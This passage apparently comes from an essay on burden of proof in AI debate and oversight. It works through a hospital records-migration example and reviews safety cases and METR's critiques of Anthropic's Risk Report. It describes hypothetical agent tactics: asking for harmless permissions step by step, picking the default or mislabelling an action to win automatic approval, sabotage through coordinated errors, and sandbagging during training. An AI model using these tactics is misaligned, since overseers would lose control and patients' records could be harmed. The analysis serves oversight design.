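| Refuse everything | 0 | 900 | Above 144 |

At the hospital's ratio of 19, putting the burden on the proposer is clearly worthwhile, because the total loss is 275 units (5 × 19 + 180), compared with 615 under equal burdens. But about two thirds of the proposals the judge refuses under this rule are sound.

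The break-even point also depends on how many of the agent's proposals are sound. If only 500 of the 1,000 were sound and the approval rates stayed the same, the burden would be worthwhile whenever *H* was more than 0.6 times *B*. If 990 were sound, *H* would have to be more than 59 times *B*. A burden that suits an unreliable agent can therefore do more harm than good as the agent improves, unless the hospital also trusts it with more dangerous work.

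A hospital could easily misjudge this trade-off because it sees only one of the two mistakes. Patients complain when an approved program deletes their appointments, but nobody runs a program that the judge refused, so nobody learns that it would have worked. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that use software tools, scores agents for both unsafe actions and needless refusals. Its grader for unsafe actions may call the evidence "ambiguous", while its grader for refusals has to decide whether a refusal was justified. The hospital could estimate how often its judge refuses needlessly by running a sample of refused programs on a copy of its records.

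### Four rules for tonight's move

Suppose the critic has reported that the program drops appointments with no room number, the agent has replied, and the judge now thinks the move has a 90 percent chance of being sound. *H* is 19 and *B* is 1.

If the rule is to refuse unless the agent proves its case, the migration doesn't happen, because 90 percent is below the 95 percent threshold. The critic wins without showing that its objection was correct. The expected loss is 0.9, the chance that the hospital has turned down a good migration.

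If the rule is to approve unless the critic proves a fault, the move goes ahead, because a 10 percent chance of a fault is not proof. The expected loss is 0.1 × 19, or 1.9. This rule suits routine actions whose failures do little harm. It also suits a critic that can find nearly every fault, because its failure to find one is then good evidence that none exists.

The hospital could instead have the judge compare the move with a named alternative, as in a debate over a counterplan. The critic might propose testing the program on a copy of the records and moving the originals on Saturday. If the delay and the test cost 0.4 and leave only a 1 percent chance of a fault, the expected cost is about 0.6, which is lower than that of either approving or refusing the move tonight. A judge who heard only arguments for and against moving the records tonight might never consider waiting until Saturday.

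Comparing actions identifies only the best one on the list, which may still be bad. *No Action Without a NOD* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, has a baseline form of debate in which a judge picks the best of three candidate actions. The judge's instructions don't include an option to reject all three, so it has to pick one even if every candidate would refund the wrong customer. The hospital should therefore always include leaving the records where they are among the options.

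Finally, an undecided judge could pass the decision to the hospital's database administrator. If asking lowers the value of the outcome by *C* and the administrator is always right, the judge should approve without asking only when *p* is above 1 − *C*/*H*, and refuse without asking only when *p* is below *C*/*B*. With *C* at 0.3, the judge should approve above 98.4 percent, refuse below 30 percent, and ask in between.

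Asking this often risks "approval fatigue", which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes as people clicking "approve" by reflex when they see too many requests. The paper recommends blocking some dangerous actions outright, allowing low-risk ones automatically, and sending only the rest to a person. As the last row below shows, an administrator who approves everything is worse than no administrator.

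| What the hospital does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Approves tonight's move | 1.9 |
| Refuses it | 0.9 |
| Tests the program and moves the records on Saturday | About 0.6 |
| Asks an administrator who is always right | 0.3 |
| Asks an administrator who approves everything | 2.2 |

### Undoing the move, and stopping halfway

Now suppose the hospital keeps the old database running alongside the new one, so that it can switch back with a loss of 1. If staff were certain to notice any fault in time, *H* would fall from 19 to 1 and the threshold from 95 to 50 percent. The move would pass easily at 90 percent, even with the burden of proof on the agent.

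The ability to undo an action helps little unless staff can reliably detect that it has failed. If they catch nine in ten bad migrations, the loss is 1 in each of those cases and 19 in the tenth, so the average loss is 2.8 and the threshold is 74 percent. If they catch only half, the average loss is 10 and the threshold is 91 percent.

The ability to reverse the move also expires. By Wednesday, patients will have booked hundreds of appointments in the new database, and switching back would lose them. The agent should therefore have to prove that the hospital can reverse the move, and for how long, before a lower threshold applies. Some effects can't be reversed at all. If the program sends patient records to the wrong company, restoring the database won't get them back.

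Stopping a move halfway has different consequences from refusing it at the start. Suppose the critic objects when half of the appointments have been transferred. Stopping leaves the clinic working from two incomplete databases, a loss of 10 whether or not the program is sound. Finishing with a faulty program is a loss of 19. Continuing wrongly is now only 9 worse than stopping, and stopping wrongly is 10 worse than finishing, so the threshold for continuing falls to 9/19, or 47 percent.

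A rule of "refuse when in doubt" was sensible at midnight but would do harm here. The hospital may also have a third option, returning the transferred appointments to the old database. But that change has its own risks, and the agent would need to have tested it beforehand.

An agent could exploit this by first asking for permission to do something harmless, such as switching off the old database's nightly update, knowing that this would make the next request hard to refuse. If the hospital debates each action separately, every approval can be correct at the time, and the hospital can still end up with an outcome it would never have agreed to. Holding one debate over the whole plan, with the stopping points fixed in advance, removes much of this opportunity.

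### Who chooses the default

At 90 percent, tonight's move fails under one default and passes under another, so a debater who could choose the default would not need to win the argument. For example, the agent could schedule the migration for midnight and ask whether anyone wants to cancel it, which would make the critic the one asking for a change. Under the comparison rule, the agent could make its plan look good by comparing it with a much worse alternative, such as moving the records during Monday's clinic.

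The hospital should set the default for each type of action before it sees the proposal. The people who decide should answer to those who suffer from both lost records and slow ones. A department blamed for lost records but not for slow ones will set the standard of proof too high, and a supplier paid for each migration will set it too low.

Fixing the types of action in advance shifts the dispute to which type an action belongs to. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do, and treats accurate sorting as critical. An agent seeking automatic approval will describe its action as small and reversible. The hospital can let the critic dispute that label, but the dispute needs a default too. A reasonable default would be to treat a disputed action as irreversible until a test shows it can be undone,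 since the test usually takes little effort.

The published default will still need some exceptions. For example, a rule that favours leaving the old database alone is out of date if the database is failing during the debate. Either side could then ask for a different default, but it should have to prove the unusual fact to someone other than the judge of the main debate, and the published rule should hold until it does.

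### Debates that end without a winner

Irving and colleagues let a debater claim not to know the answer only if it can defend that claim against its opponent. In their vacation example, Alice might argue that nobody can choose between Alaska and Bali because they are too different. To rebut her, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets or makes hard to weigh.

They also point out that a question can have an answer even if the debate can't explore every part of it. In one of their small game trees, a line of play runs too deep for the debate to explore, but one player can avoid that line and still secure the result. The unexplored line is then no reason to call the answer unknown. Similarly, the hospital's critic may be right that nobody knows whether the transfer will take two hours or four, but the judge can ignore that uncertainty if the transfer would finish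 before the clinic opens at eight either way.

This balance is hard to check. If a debater says it doesn't know so often that debate becomes useless, everyone will notice. Irving and colleagues add that nobody may notice when a debater confidently answers a question it should have called unanswerable and the opponent can't show that it was unanswerable.

Anthropic's 2023 design lets a debate end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. This is meant to make obfuscated arguments less effective, since a judge who can't follow a case doesn't have to rule on it. But in Anthropic's reported experiments, the judge always had to choose between two answers. After training, it was right 77.7 percent of the time, and it is unknown how many of its mistakes it would have left undecided given the option.

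Irving and colleagues wrote that honest ignorance is fine, while successful lies could be disastrous. That is true of a question-answering system, because someone who gets no answer can look elsewhere. At the hospital, the default takes effect if the debate is undecided, so the debater it favours has a reason to create confusion instead of trying to win.

The judge should therefore report how its opinion changed during the debate, as well as whether it is unsure. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points. If each new statement still reverses that opinion at the end, the debate hasn't worked. The hospital could use the same test. If the judge has settled at 90 percent, it has learned what it can from the debate, and the hospital can decide the case by applying the threshold. But a judge that swings between 40 and 95 percent with each speech needs more time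 or another method, because applying the default at that point would reward whoever spoke last.

### The critic's veto

The obvious objection to a default of refusal is that a critic that has learned to raise unfounded doubts could block any proposal. In the illustrative example, if the critic learned to defeat every proposal, placing the burden on the proposer would mean refusing every proposal. Equal burdens would then have a lower expected loss unless *H* was more than 28.5 times *B*.

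The veto's strength depends on the threshold. Lowering a judge's confidence that a move is sound from 97 percent to below 95 cuts the odds from about 32 to 1 to below 19 to 1. A general warning can do that if the judge thinks it is about 1.7 times as likely to arise when a move is faulty as when it is sound. If the hospital can undo the move and the threshold is 74 percent, that ratio must be 11 or 12, and vague warnings no longer work. Making actions easier to reverse weakens the veto without imposing extra requirements on the critic.

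Requiring the critic to show a fault on a test record would also stop vague warnings. However, it would let through faults that the critic suspects but can't locate.

Another reply is that a refusal needn't be final. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) studies AI agents that hold back when they are unsure. It distinguishes agents that stop because they lack information from agents that pause for approval before a sensitive or irreversible step. It also checks whether an agent that stops suggests a concrete next step. A judge at the hospital could likewise refuse the move "until the agent has restored one day's appointments from the backup". If the agent can do that by tomorrow, the veto delays the move by one night.

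Repeated requests make it more likely that a harmful proposal will be approved. If the judge approves 5 percent of harmful proposals and each hearing is independent, an agent that makes a harmful proposal on each of ten nights has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one approved. The hospital should let the agent return only with something new, and should show each judge the earlier objections.

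Defenders of the refusal default can also point out that the opposite default rewards an agent for programs too complicated to check. When the hospital can't tell which side is right, one side has to win by default. The hospital can choose the side whose win would do less damage, which is usually the critic if the action can't be undone.

### When the developer has to prove its case

AI developers sometimes take on the burden of proof by making a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then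 resets the data centre.

The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as anyone could.
2. An agent that plays that well gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a fixed limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

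As with the stock issues, a critic who defeats any one of the four defeats the case. The fourth depends on the setting being "low-stakes", meaning that serious harm would require many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being bad. If sabotaging the research would require five bad actions, the chance of five or more is about 0.3 percent. If a single bad action is enough to do serious harm, as it might be at the hospital, the chance of at least one is 63 percent.

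The independence assumption is optimistic, because an agent trying to sabotage the research would choose errors that work together. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and rely on the resets to stop errors accumulating from one run to the next.

In this scheme, debate continues during use, but mostly after the agent has acted. A debate evaluates each action, and the company retrains the agent at intervals. At the end, the company holds *n* debates on the finished paper and uses it only if it passes them all. With the equal burdens of the illustrative example, three independent debates would pass 86 percent of sound proposals and 2.7 percent of harmful ones. Both figures are better than those with the burden on the proposer. However, three debates in front of the same judge are not independent. If the judge has a blind spot, a harmful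 proposal that passes one debate because of it will probably pass all three.

For high-stakes actions, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating the candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, which would make their scheme much more like the hospital's. They say this wouldn't fully fix the fourth claim, and that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind. For example, no one knows how to show that a model hasn't held back its best strategies during training. Their diagram leaves the evidence for some claims blank, which is useful because readers can see exactly what the developer still has to provide.

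Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a case of this kind for real models. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, rests on eight numbered claims. The section argues separately about threats the company could reverse and those it could not.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

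The two findings are consistent, because a reader can think a conclusion is likely and still find that its author hasn't proved it to the standard the stakes require. If a wrong approval would be 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold for approval is 99.9 percent, and a best guess falls well short of that. An argument that relies on a model's limited abilities also has to be made again for each stronger model.

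Jurkovic and colleagues were more constrained than a negative team. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. For a November review of a different section, METR had much more access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic had the burden of proof but also set the standard, and it had updated its threshold for such automation since its previous report.

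METR had reached similar split verdicts earlier in the year. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR accepted this conclusion partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence, but a developer can get it only after releasing the model, so it can't inform the decision to release it.

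A burden of proof also needs a consequence for failing to meet it. At the hospital, the consequence is that the records stay where they are. The models in Anthropic's report were already in use, so an inadequate case left them in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that its current safety policy dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's description is right, the company still has to argue its case, but slowing down or stopping is no longer the default when that case is inadequate.

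Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying safety cases is premature because companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. Cotra thinks companies urgently need to produce far more evidence. In a debater's terms, they haven't yet met the burden of production, so there is little point in arguing about the burden of persuasion. Cotra also wants outside investigators to work less like opponents of a safety case and more like scientists, who form their own hypotheses and publish the evidence so that readers can judge it. The hospital could do the same by paying someone to run the migration program on a copy of the records and report what happened, with no reward for either verdict.
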